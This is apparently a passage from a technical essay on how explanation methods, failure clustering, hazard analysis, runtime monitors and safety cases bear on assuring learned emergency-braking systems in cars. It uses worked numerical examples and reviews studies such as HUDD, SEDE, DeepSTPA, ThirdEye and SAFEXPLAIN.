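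The images for the driver-monitoring networks came from simulators, so the researchers could compare the groups with the simulator settings. For three of these networks, they listed in advance the setting values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze close to the boundary between two classes. Thirteen of the 15 gaze groups they checked matched a value on the list, as did 15 of 17 groups for head position and 8 of 14 for closed eyes.

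These matches show that the groups are meaningful, but engineers could have found the same causes by sorting the errors by simulator setting. The groups that matched nothing on the list are better evidence for the method, because sorting by setting would not have revealed what their images had in common. Two of the head-position groups showed visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images. Some of the closed-eye groups showed narrow eyes, a feature the simulator had no setting for. However, the researchers identified these features by looking at the images and did not report an experiment to test their effect, such as darkening the teeth and running the network again.

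It is also unclear how much the saliency maps contribute. The 2020 study compared HUDD with inspecting every failed image, not with another way of grouping them. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), by HUDD's developers, describes an alternative that groups the images by general visual features, without using the tested network's maps. If both methods reveal the same causes, grouping by visual similarity is enough and engineers do not need the explanations.

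HUDD can also select new images that resemble the failures, for engineers to label and add to the training data. This raised the accuracy of a network that locates facial features from 45.0% to 75.2%, while adding new images without using HUDD's groups, with the same amount of labelling, raised it to 73.8%. Across the six networks, HUDD beat the best alternative by only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from having more data. Even that advantage may be overstated, because Fahmy and colleagues measured accuracy on the same test images whose failures had guided the selection.

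*HUDD* (2022), a later paper about the tool, argues that this kind of retraining helps engineers show that they have taken measures to improve safety, as ISO 21448 expects. The retraining is evidence of a reasonable effort, but engineers would need to test the detector on images not used in retraining to show that it has improved.

#### From a group of images to a rule

An engineer who looks at a group of failed images may notice that the heads are turned to the left but overlook that the light always comes from one side. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) address this problem with SEDE, a method presented in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*. SEDE starts from groups of real images and adjusts a simulator until it produces images with similar internal maps. It then searches for similar images that the network gets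 wrong and others that the network gets right. Finally, a program compares the two sets and states the difference as a rule, for example that the network misjudges the gaze when the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees.

For a braking detector, the rule might be that it misses white vehicles when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon. Engineers can test such a rule by generating new images that fit it, and they can estimate how often the condition occurs on the road. Suppose it occurs in 2% of approaches to a stationary vehicle, and the detector misses 40% of the vehicles in those approaches but only 0.5% in the rest. Engineers who looked only at the overall miss rate of 1.3% would not see that more than 60% of the misses occur in that 2% of approaches.

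SEDE produced simulated images for 27 of the 31 groups of failures in three driver-monitoring networks, but for one of those 27 it found no images that the network got wrong. The researchers suspect jewellery was the cause, because the simulator could not draw it. A braking simulator without low sun or wet roads would have the same limitation. The networks' accuracy fell by as much as 80% in the conditions that SEDE's rules described. However, the real test images for two of the three networks showed only one person, so some of the rules may describe that person's face more than a general weakness. The searches were also slow, averaging 80 hours in total with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one.

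### Describing where emergency braking fails

Engineers can fit a decision tree to the results of crash-avoidance tests so that it predicts whether the car will hit something. Unlike the surrogate trees discussed earlier, which imitate a controller, this tree can describe failures of the whole braking function, including the detector, the controller and the brakes. It does not have to match the network's internal workings.

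Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used trees in this way for simulated AEB tests in 2018. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes a typical test, in which a car drives along an urban street and a pedestrian starts to cross. Engineers vary settings such as speed between tests. The tree then groups the tests by their settings, and the engineers run more tests in the groups with the most failures. The paper also describes a self-parking car with AEB, where a pillar or a parked vehicle hides the pedestrian.

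Suppose the tree shows that most tests end in a collision when the car is going faster than 15 m/s and the pedestrian appears less than 20 m ahead. Some of these collisions may be unavoidable. At 16 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s, the car needs 17.9 m to stop on a dry road, so even a perfect detector and controller could not keep it from hitting a person standing 15 m away. A collision with someone standing 19 m away would indicate a fault.

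A tree can also find a pattern where none exists. If AEB fails in 5% of tests regardless of the settings, and a tree divides 1,000 tests into 50 random groups of 20, there is a 55% probability that at least one group will contain four or more failures. That group would look like a weak spot with a failure rate of at least 20%. A real tree is even more likely to produce such groups, because it chooses its divisions to separate failures from successes. Running new tests with settings from the suspect group can show whether the weak spot is real. In 200 new tests, a failure rate of 5% would produce about 10 failures, and a rate of 20% would produce about 40.

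A table of the tests sorted by speed and distance could reveal the same weak spot. A tree is more useful when a fault appears only under several conditions at once, because a table of ten conditions with five values each would have almost ten million cells.

Yaacov and colleagues recently tested whether guided searches find anything that random trials would not. They gave three methods 400 simulated drives each to find a change in the obstacles that would prevent a crash. The first method changed obstacles at random. The second, an earlier method called DeCaF, used a tree fitted to past successes and failures. The third changed only the obstacles in a necessary explanation, which is a smallest set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash.

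In the simpler of two simulators, random changes and necessary explanations always prevented the crash, but DeCaF sometimes failed. In the more detailed simulator, the necessary explanations succeeded most often and led to smaller changes. On one winding track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.34 on the study's distance scale, compared with 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random search. A small change is more useful to an engineer because it leaves fewer possible reasons for the different outcome. The necessary explanations therefore made the causes easier to isolate even in the simpler simulator, where random changes prevented just as many crashes.

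#### Finding a condition that nobody recorded

In *AI for Safety*, a study published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023) looked for gaps in data using a readable model, a random forest that assesses another model from the outside. They examined the groups of similar situations that the forest's trees had formed, and asked whether poor estimates in a group came from the inputs, the data or the forest itself.

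For braking, suppose one group contains 100 approaches with nearly the same gap, speed and light, but the detector registers the vehicle in only half of them. If neither more data nor a different type of model improves the estimates, the forest is probably missing an input that separates the successes from the failures.

Kurzidem and colleagues identified fog density as a missing input by eliminating the other possibilities. They call it an "unknown unknown", a term associated with ISO 21448, although engineers already know that fog is a hazard and it was unknown only in that the forest did not receive it as an input. A table of error rates by recorded condition would not have listed fog either, but engineers can use a group with unexplained mixed results to decide which recordings to examine. To confirm the finding, they can add fog density to the inputs and check whether the estimates improve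 on new data.

### Hazard analysis of a learned braking controller

Engineers also look for hazards before they have any failures to sort. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they draw the control loop of sensors, controller, brakes and car, and ask how each command could become dangerous. A command can be missing, come when it should not or at the wrong time, or last too long or too short a time. For a brake command, examples include failing to brake for the stationary vehicle, phantom braking, late braking, and releasing the brake 12 m before the obstacle.

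*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Most considered only the finished system in operation, and all treated the trained model as a single block. The paper proposes DeepSTPA, which extends STPA's diagram of the system to include the stages of developing the model and the layers inside it, and demonstrates the method on the pedestrian-braking controller of Chae and colleagues.

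The analysis covers hazards from development, such as an incomplete reward function and wrong training settings. It also covers hazards inside the network, such as filters that extract too little information from the input, and errors in the estimated rewards that lead the controller to choose the wrong braking level. For each hazard, the analysis looks for causes and then derives safety requirements. For example, if the estimated rewards are wrong because collisions are rare in training, developers could add intermediate rewards.

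The reward function that Chae and colleagues published penalises early braking and collisions with the pedestrian, but it has no term for a car behind. An engineer who notices this can add a following car to the simulator and measure how often the controller's braking causes a rear-end collision. Ordinary analysis of the controller's failures would not have revealed the problem, because the original simulations could not record that kind of collision.

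The hazards inside the network are less convincing. The filters belong to convolutional layers, which usually process images, but this controller receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's position as numbers. One recommended remedy is to replay past experiences during training, which Chae and colleagues were already doing. Both points suggest that the analysis describes what can go wrong in networks of this general kind, not what this one learned. In that sense, DeepSTPA explains the design and development of a controller but not its decisions.

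By their own ratings, Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA only "partially", though DeepSTPA takes more time and is more complex. They do not report testing whether any of the hazards occurs in the trained controller, and DeepSTPA's longer list may still be incomplete.

Other hazard analyses focus on how much an error matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, analyse braking for a stationary vehicle without an explanation method. They start with the dangerous behaviour, such as an interruption in braking, and work backwards to the sequences of detection errors that could cause it. They point out that a single missed detection is usually harmless because the car can brake harder afterwards, but a long run of misses can make a collision unavoidable.

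The number of successive misses a car can tolerate follows from its stopping distance. A car travelling at 16 m/s, 40 m from the vehicle, needs 13.1 m to stop under full braking. That leaves 26.9 m, which the car covers in 1.68 s, or 1.38 s after subtracting the usual 0.3 s delay. At ten images a second, the detector can therefore miss the vehicle in 13 successive images without causing a collision, but not in 14. HUDD and SEDE group individual images and do not account for this difference. Engineers could first find the recordings with dangerously long runs of misses, then use HUDD or SEDE to look for a common cause.

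### Warnings while the car is driving

If unusual saliency maps tend to accompany mistakes, a car could use them as a warning. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network trained to predict the errors of PilotNet, which steers a car from camera images. A steering error of more than five degrees counted as a failure, and the car would alert the driver if the second network predicted one. The second network detected failures better from saliency maps than from the original images. The maps therefore made some information about failures easier to use, but a steering network makes different mistakes from a braking network.

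ThirdEye, which Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need examples of failures. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes how it turns an attention map, a type of saliency map, into a single suspicion score. The score is either the average value of the map's pixels or the error a network makes when it compresses and rebuilds the map. ThirdEye raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

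SelfOracle, an earlier system, monitors the camera image directly, much like the familiarity check in SMIRK. It detects unusual scenes, while ThirdEye detects unusual responses by the network. Of the two, only ThirdEye could in principle detect a network that responds to the wrong part of an ordinary scene. But the 2024 paper warns that producing the maps takes so much computation that using them while driving may not be feasible. The paper also examines a third option, which is to estimate the model's own uncertainty.

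*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also presents a monitor that does not use explanations, this one for emergency braking. In the braking system, a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a simulated camera image, and a learned controller uses the distance and speed to set the braking force. The controller is meant to stop the car 1 to 3 m before the obstacle. After training on 8,160 images, the distance network had an average error of 0.56 m on test images. The monitor checks for images unlike the training data, where the error could be larger. To improve on this simpler check, an explanation-based monitor would have to find failures that it misses, or find the same failures sooner.

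The acceptable error rate for any of these monitors depends on what the car does after an alarm. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it flags 360 images an hour by mistake. Many would come in consecutive runs that each form a single alarm, but the driver would still get many false warnings. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means 3.6 wrongly flagged images an hour.

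If the car braked fully at every alarm, each false alarm would cause phantom braking. Alerting the driver is less dangerous but takes longer. At 16 m/s, a driver who needs 1.5 s to react would need the warning at least 37 m before the stationary vehicle, when that vehicle is still small in the image. In the running example, the car is already within 20 m, so the warning would come too late.

A gentler response may be more suitable for lasting conditions such as fog. If the car slows from 16 to 12 m/s, its stopping distance, including the delay, falls from 17.9 to 10.9 m. A false alarm then delays the trip only slightly. Before relying on any of these responses, a manufacturer would need detection and false-alarm rates from drives not used to set the threshold. It would also have to count an alarm as successful only if it came early enough to prevent the collision.

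### Explaining a braking decision after a crash

An investigator usually begins with one failure and wants to know what caused it. For a learned detector, that requires running the same model again on the same inputs. Several kinds of data have to survive the crash:

- the camera images and radar data exactly as the model received them,
- the camera's calibration and anything the software remembered from earlier images,
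- the model's version, including its weights, and the thresholds in the surrounding software,
- the list of detected objects with their confidences, the brake demand and the measured deceleration, all on the same clock.

The memory of earlier images matters because the same image can lead to different decisions. The controller of Chae and colleagues, for example, uses the last five time steps, so an investigator with only the final one could not reproduce its output. For a model that uses random numbers, such as Alpamayo, the investigator also needs the random seed. The model's version matters because a manufacturer can change the software remotely, and an explanation of the current version may not apply to the one that was driving. The manufacturer therefore has to keep every version it has released.

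Before explaining a decision, the investigator should check that the rerun produces the recorded output. If the car's log shows that the camera detected no vehicle but the rerun detects one, the rerun is missing some part of the original situation, and a saliency map of it would explain a different decision from the one the car made.

The recording also has to begin early enough. A car travelling at 71 mph (31.7 m/s) needs about 61 m to stop on a dry road, including a delay of 0.3 s, so its last chance to avoid a stationary vehicle comes 1.9 s before impact. In a crash like the one in Philadelphia, the images from before that moment matter most. Storing them is difficult because an uncompressed two-megapixel colour image takes up about 6 MB, so ten seconds at ten images a second take up 600 MB per camera. Compression reduces this but alters the pixels, which could change the result for a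 vehicle that the detector only just missed.

*2.8 Explainability*, a page by Omeiza and Kunze in the University of York's guidance on the safety of autonomous systems, lists accident investigators among the people who need explanations. It cites a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to query a vehicle's decision system after an incident, and that the vehicle should store key data from before, during and after an accident. Omeiza and Kunze consider the existing rules too general and call for more specific ones. Their page does not specify which inputs to store, for how long or at what quality.

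US and UN rules for event data recorders in ordinary cars do not fill this gap. They mainly cover signals such as speed and brake use in the seconds around a crash, and do not require camera images. An investigator can use those signals to establish when and how hard the car braked, but cannot rerun the detector without the images.

Omeiza and Kunze also describe explanations that combine road rules, observations and the car's actions in a tree. As in the Molly problem, an investigator could already learn from a good log that the car had registered no obstacle. To find out why the camera had missed a stationary vehicle, the investigator could use a saliency map or a counterfactual search to choose what to change in the image, such as the brightness of the vehicle's rear or the glare beside it. Running the detector on the altered images would then show which changes make it detect the vehicle.

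## How much weight an explanation carries in a safety case

When an explanation suggests a fault, engineers can test for it and repair the controller, but an explanation that shows nothing wrong gives them nothing obvious to test. A manufacturer that cites such explanations in its safety case has to state which claim they support, and an assessor has to judge how much more likely they make that claim.

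### A pattern for arguing that a model is interpretable

Safety engineers often reuse an argument as a pattern, a template with blanks for the details of a particular system. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, propose one for explanations. Its top claim is that the model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". A manufacturer fills in the blanks by specifying the model or component, the kind of interpretability needed, and who will receive the explanation, when and in what setting.

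Three sub-claims support the top claim. The table applies them to an investigation into why the detector in the running example missed the stationary vehicle, and gives examples of suitable evidence.

| Sub-claim | What the manufacturer has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right method | The method explains the right thing, here a single missed detection, and describes the model faithfully enough | Tests in which engineers alter the highlighted regions and run the detector again |
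| Right context | The explanation reaches the right people at the right time and in the right setting | A trial in which investigators reproduce a recorded decision from the stored images and software |
| Right format | Those people can understand the explanation | A trial in which investigators use explanations to identify causes that the testers already know |

When an explanation is needed depends on how the system is used. Ward and Habli suggest that a doctor may need one with every automated diagnosis, while an autonomous vehicle may need to provide one only after an incident.

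Faithfulness is the hardest property of an explanation to establish. Ward and Habli cite research showing that explanations can mislead people even when they closely match the model's outputs.

Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease in two steps. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Doctors work in the same order, so they can check the map before accepting the diagnosis. Neither network is itself explained. The explanation is the system's own structure, so Ward and Habli consider it faithful by definition.

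The list of detected objects serves the same purpose in a conventional braking function. An engineer can check whether the list included the stationary vehicle when the decision software acted on it, but if the vehicle is missing, the list doesn't show why the detector left it out.

A manufacturer could prove every claim in this pattern for a car that brakes too late, because the top claim is about understanding, not safety. Ward and Habli therefore intend the pattern as one part of a wider safety case. They had not yet tried it with practitioners when they published it.

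### Two claims about the same controller

A safety argument for a medical model shows where explanations can fit in that wider case. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) studied a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. They used feature attribution to support the claim that the network relies on medically relevant inputs. The highest-ranked inputs, such as the level of sedation and the oxygen setting, agreed with published checklists and clinicians' opinions. This agreement shows the ranking is plausible, but the safety case still needs separate evidence that the attribution method is faithful to the network.

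To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues examined one patient who the network predicted would stay on the ventilator. They generated three counterfactuals, the smallest of which changed five of the 25 inputs. They take this as evidence of robustness for that patient only, and mark the general claim as unfinished in their diagram of the argument. Strictly, even the claim about one patient needs more support, because three examples cannot rule out a smaller change that the search missed. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety", and that a model like theirs will often also need clinical trials.

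A similar argument is possible for the running example. Suppose the engineers want to rule out the brake-lamp fault, in which a controller learns to brake when it sees the dashboard lamp lit. With invented figures, part of the safety case could read:

- Claim: on the test set, brake demand does not depend on the brake lamp.
- Conditions: the test set contains 2,000 recorded approaches to a stationary vehicle. The claim covers one software version, and "does not depend" means that the demand changes by less than 0.1 m/s².
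- Evidence: for each approach, a counterfactual explanation states how the demand would have differed with the lamp in the other state. Engineers obtained it by editing the lamp in the image and running the controller again. The largest change was 0.04 m/s².
- Check on the method: the engineers deliberately trained 60 other networks to copy the lamp, and the same procedure exposed all of them.

An assessor can dispute each line. The edited images might look unrealistic, or the controller might respond to the lamp's reflection in the windscreen, which the engineers left unchanged. Even 60 successes out of 60 in the check on the method are consistent with a miss rate of up to 5%, by the rule of three. But the assessor knows what the claim means and could repeat the experiment.

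The explanations would not support a second claim, that the controller brakes in time in all its operating conditions. That claim also depends on the brakes and the road, and it covers situations outside the test set. Two million recorded approaches would strengthen the claim about the lamp but would still include no measurements of a wet road.

The claim about the lamp belongs under the broader claim. If the controller waits for the lamp before braking, both claims are false. Showing that it ignores the lamp rules out only one fault among many. The controller could still copy the driver by continuing whatever deceleration it finds in the speed record, and ruling that out takes another claim and another experiment.

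### Reassuring and alarming explanations

The weight of an explanation depends on how often an equally plausible explanation would appear if the controller were defective. In an invented example, engineers review explanations of 100 sound and 100 defective controllers. They find the explanation plausible for 95 of the sound controllers and 80 of the defective ones.

| Explanation | Sound controllers | Defective controllers | Share that are sound |
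|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95 | 80 | 95/175 = 54% |
| Implausible | 5 | 20 | 5/25 = 20% |

Before seeing an explanation, an assessor should be 50% confident that a controller from this group is sound. A plausible explanation raises that confidence to only 54%, while an implausible one lowers it to 20%. The 95% in the assumptions is the share of sound controllers that produce plausible explanations, so it should not be read as the probability that a controller with a plausible explanation is sound.

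The same calculation works from any starting point if the assessor uses odds, meaning the probability that the controller is sound divided by the probability that it is defective:

new odds = old odds × P(result | sound) / P(result | defective)

A plausible explanation multiplies the odds that the controller has no defect by 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, and an implausible one multiplies them by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. If other evidence has already made the assessor 99% confident, a plausible explanation raises this to 99.2%, while an implausible one lowers it to 96.1%, which almost quadruples the estimated chance of a defect.

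The figure for defective controllers is high because a fault often leaves the explanation unchanged, as with the controller that releases the brake between 8 and 12 m, and because an unfaithful explanation method often hides the fault.

Explaining more decisions helps only if each explanation offers a new chance of exposing the fault. If the results were independent, ten plausible explanations would raise confidence from 50% to 85%, and 27 would raise it to 99%. But ten images taken during the same approach are nearly identical. If their explanations were bound to look alike, all ten would raise confidence only to 54%, the same as one explanation would.

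Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. Suppose a manufacturer applies three methods, each with the error rates above and independent of the others, and submits the most reassuring result. At least one explanation would look plausible for 99.99% of sound controllers and 99.2% of defective ones, so the assessor's confidence that the controller is sound would rise from 50% to 50.2%. The assessor needs to know about the two results the manufacturer left out to judge the one it submitted.

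A reassuring result can be strong evidence for a narrower claim. In the lamp example, the trial with 60 deliberately faulty networks suggests that at most 5% of networks that copy the lamp would pass the check. If 95% of networks that ignore the lamp pass it, a pass raises confidence from 50% to at least 95% that a network ignores the lamp. The same result is very weak evidence that the car brakes in time, because a controller with any other fault could pass just as easily.

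An implausible explanation does not prove that a controller is faulty. In the table, one in five controllers with such an explanation is sound, and a saliency map can look strange because the method that produced it is wrong. The explanation still gives engineers something specific to test, as in the fault-finding studies. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) warn of the opposite danger, that explanations presented as more rigorous and complete than they are will contribute to unjustified trust.

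### What certification experts expect

People who work on certification disagree about whether explanations belong in it. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts, conducted between January and March 2024. All lived in or came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and all knew something about both AI and certification. Three expected explanation methods to have a low impact on certification, three low to medium, eight medium and one medium to high.

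Some of the experts saw only a minor role for explanations. They argued that an assessor can already hold a model to performance thresholds, such as SMIRK's requirement to detect 93% of pedestrians, but has no comparable measure of explainability. Almost all of the 15 experts doubted that anyone could truly measure it, at least without user studies. Explanations of complex models can be too complicated to help, and different methods can disagree. One expert thought explanations would matter only once they came with guarantees, and another preferred models that people can read directly.

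Others wanted to include explanations as one small piece of evidence, alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors still making the judgement. Many of them had used explanation methods successfully. One described a project where explanations revealed errors in an image-processing model, and another had found bias in a text application. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds some of those defects is worth having even if nobody can measure how good it is.

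The invented figures above support both positions. Explanations would help engineers catch 20 of the 100 defective controllers while leading them to investigate only five sound ones, which is worthwhile for a check that takes little effort. But 80 of the 175 controllers that pass are still defective, so an assessor who sees only those 175 learns little. A manufacturer will normally have repaired whatever looked wrong before an assessment. The assessor would learn more from a log of every explanation the engineers examined, including the alarming ones, and the experiments and repairs that followed.

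Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also give explanations a limited place in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which covers AI in general. They list mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as test results, formal methods and data from use. They add that engineers cannot fully rely on understanding a large network's components, because its internal mechanisms cannot be interpreted in causal terms.

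Two of the interviewed experts were concerned that certification so far checks whether evidence conforms to the standards, with no process to check whether it is correct. Certifiers assume that a manufacturer's documents describe the real product. But a manufacturer using an explanation method can submit a false account without knowing it, or deliberately produce almost any explanation it likes. Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which current methods hardly allow, or certifiers could examine how the explanations were produced, which requires expertise in AI and in explanation methods.

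For vehicles, this worry applies more to explanations than to braking itself. Under the UN rules, a technical service drives the car and can see whether it stops. To check whether a saliency map accurately shows what the detector relies on, the service would also need access to the model and time for faithfulness tests.

Another expert pointed out that ordinary certification relies on two assumptions that learned models undermine. The first is that a test result also holds for similar inputs, so a car that brakes correctly at 20 m will also brake correctly at 19 m. The second is that competent programmers do not write software with seemingly random errors. No competent programmer would write a rule that releases the brake between 8 and 12 m, but training could produce one without anyone intending it. Explanations might restore some of the lost confidence by showing which inputs the model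 treats alike, but they would need more support than a familiar test result does.

The interviews are a small sample drawn from the researchers' own professional contacts, and they concern AI products in general. Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews would not have changed the findings, because opinions converged on using explanations either as an incomplete debugging tool or not at all. They also point out that the kind of interpretability analysis ISO 21448 recommends could become a pass/fail criterion. The 0.1 m/s² limit in the lamp example is such a criterion, and it avoids having to measure explainability as a whole.

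### What SAFEXPLAIN delivered

The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN (2022–2025) tried to make deep learning acceptable in safety-critical cars, trains and satellites. Its partners included RISE, the institute behind SMIRK. The project planned to have its own certification experts review its solutions, and then have outside experts assess them independently, according to *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal.

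The automotive case began with a plan to detect road users, estimate their distance and predict their paths, so that a self-driving car could avoid collisions. AIODP's *Enabling self-driving cars to use advanced-AI functionalities safely* (2023) describes how the partner NavInfo Europe prepared simulated inputs and outputs, which avoided the cost of real equipment. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released a version in September 2025 that runs in CARLA, a driving simulator. One component detects lanes and objects, another combines the results and uses rules to decide whether to brake, and a third monitors detection quality and looks for anomalies. A visual overlay shows detections, warnings and the system's state, "supporting debugging and explainability".

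In the running example, the overlay could show an engineer whether the system had detected the stationary vehicle, which makes it useful for the same reason as the tissue map in the eye-disease system. But the overlay shows only the detector's output, and an engineer would need another method to find out why the detector missed something. The braking decision needs no explanation method because it follows rules that an engineer can read.

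Much of the project's work on trust in predictions also assesses whether predictions are reliable rather than explaining why a car braked. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers October 2022 to March 2024, describes methods that indicate whether an input differs from the training data, whether the model can make a reliable prediction, and whether the input contains enough information. For example, a detector trained only on people might receive an image of a dog, or two objects might overlap too much for it to separate them. A warning about such an input could make a safety monitor more cautious without explaining any particular decision.

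The clearest public statement about acceptance is in the same report, which says that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the project's safety lifecycle positively but does not name them. The lifecycle is a procedure for preparing data, training a model and running it in operation. The positive assessment is some evidence that this procedure fits established safety practice, but it does not show that the simulated car brakes safely or that anyone accepted an explanation as proof of a safety claim. No verdict from the outside assessors on the automotive case appears to be public.

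### Stated reasons in safety cases for language-based driving models

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents the first safety-case patterns for driving models that write reasoning traces. The patterns do not use the models' stated reasons as evidence. RAISE, the paper's method for building these safety cases, concentrates on the hazard of a passenger typing a dangerous instruction, which older driving software did not have.

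RAISE contains two patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The researchers applied both to SimLingo, a model that drives in CARLA using a camera. They combined its functions with nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, slowing down and stopping, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They also extended the usual hazard analysis to include safe instructions, because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

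If the passenger in the running example types "keep going" when the stationary vehicle is 20 m ahead, the car should still brake. A tester can check this by measuring the car's speed and position. The written reason might help a developer understand a wrong response, but the test does not depend on it.

In the analysis, stated reasons are an output the system has to produce. One of SimLingo's five listed functions is "able to provide commentary" on the driving situation, along with processing camera images and reaching the destination. These functions serve as goals in the safety case, so the commentary itself must be assured. The two patterns do not rely on it to prove that the car responds safely, and the paper leaves patterns for explainability to future work.

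The stated reasons of some driving models are only loosely connected to their actions. Before citing those reasons, a manufacturer would need faithfulness tests to support a separate claim about that connection. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues mention that explanations increase passengers' sense of safety. This could be a drawback for a safety case, since a passenger who feels safer may watch the road less closely.

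### Production braking functions

No production braking function is publicly known to have been accepted because of explanation evidence. The nearest public examples of certification concern how companies develop AI. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland audits companies' management systems for AI safety against ISO/PAS 8800, and suggests that the resulting evidence may also be relevant to vehicle approval and product liability. Such an audit can establish that a company has a sound procedure for choosing training data or investigating failures, but it does not certify an explanation of a particular braking decision.

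Explanations may already have played a part in unpublished safety cases. But the current American and UN rules for AEB do not require explanations, so there has been little occasion to decide publicly how much weight they should carry. The first such decision may come when an assessor audits a safety case under the UN regulation of June 2026 on automated driving systems.
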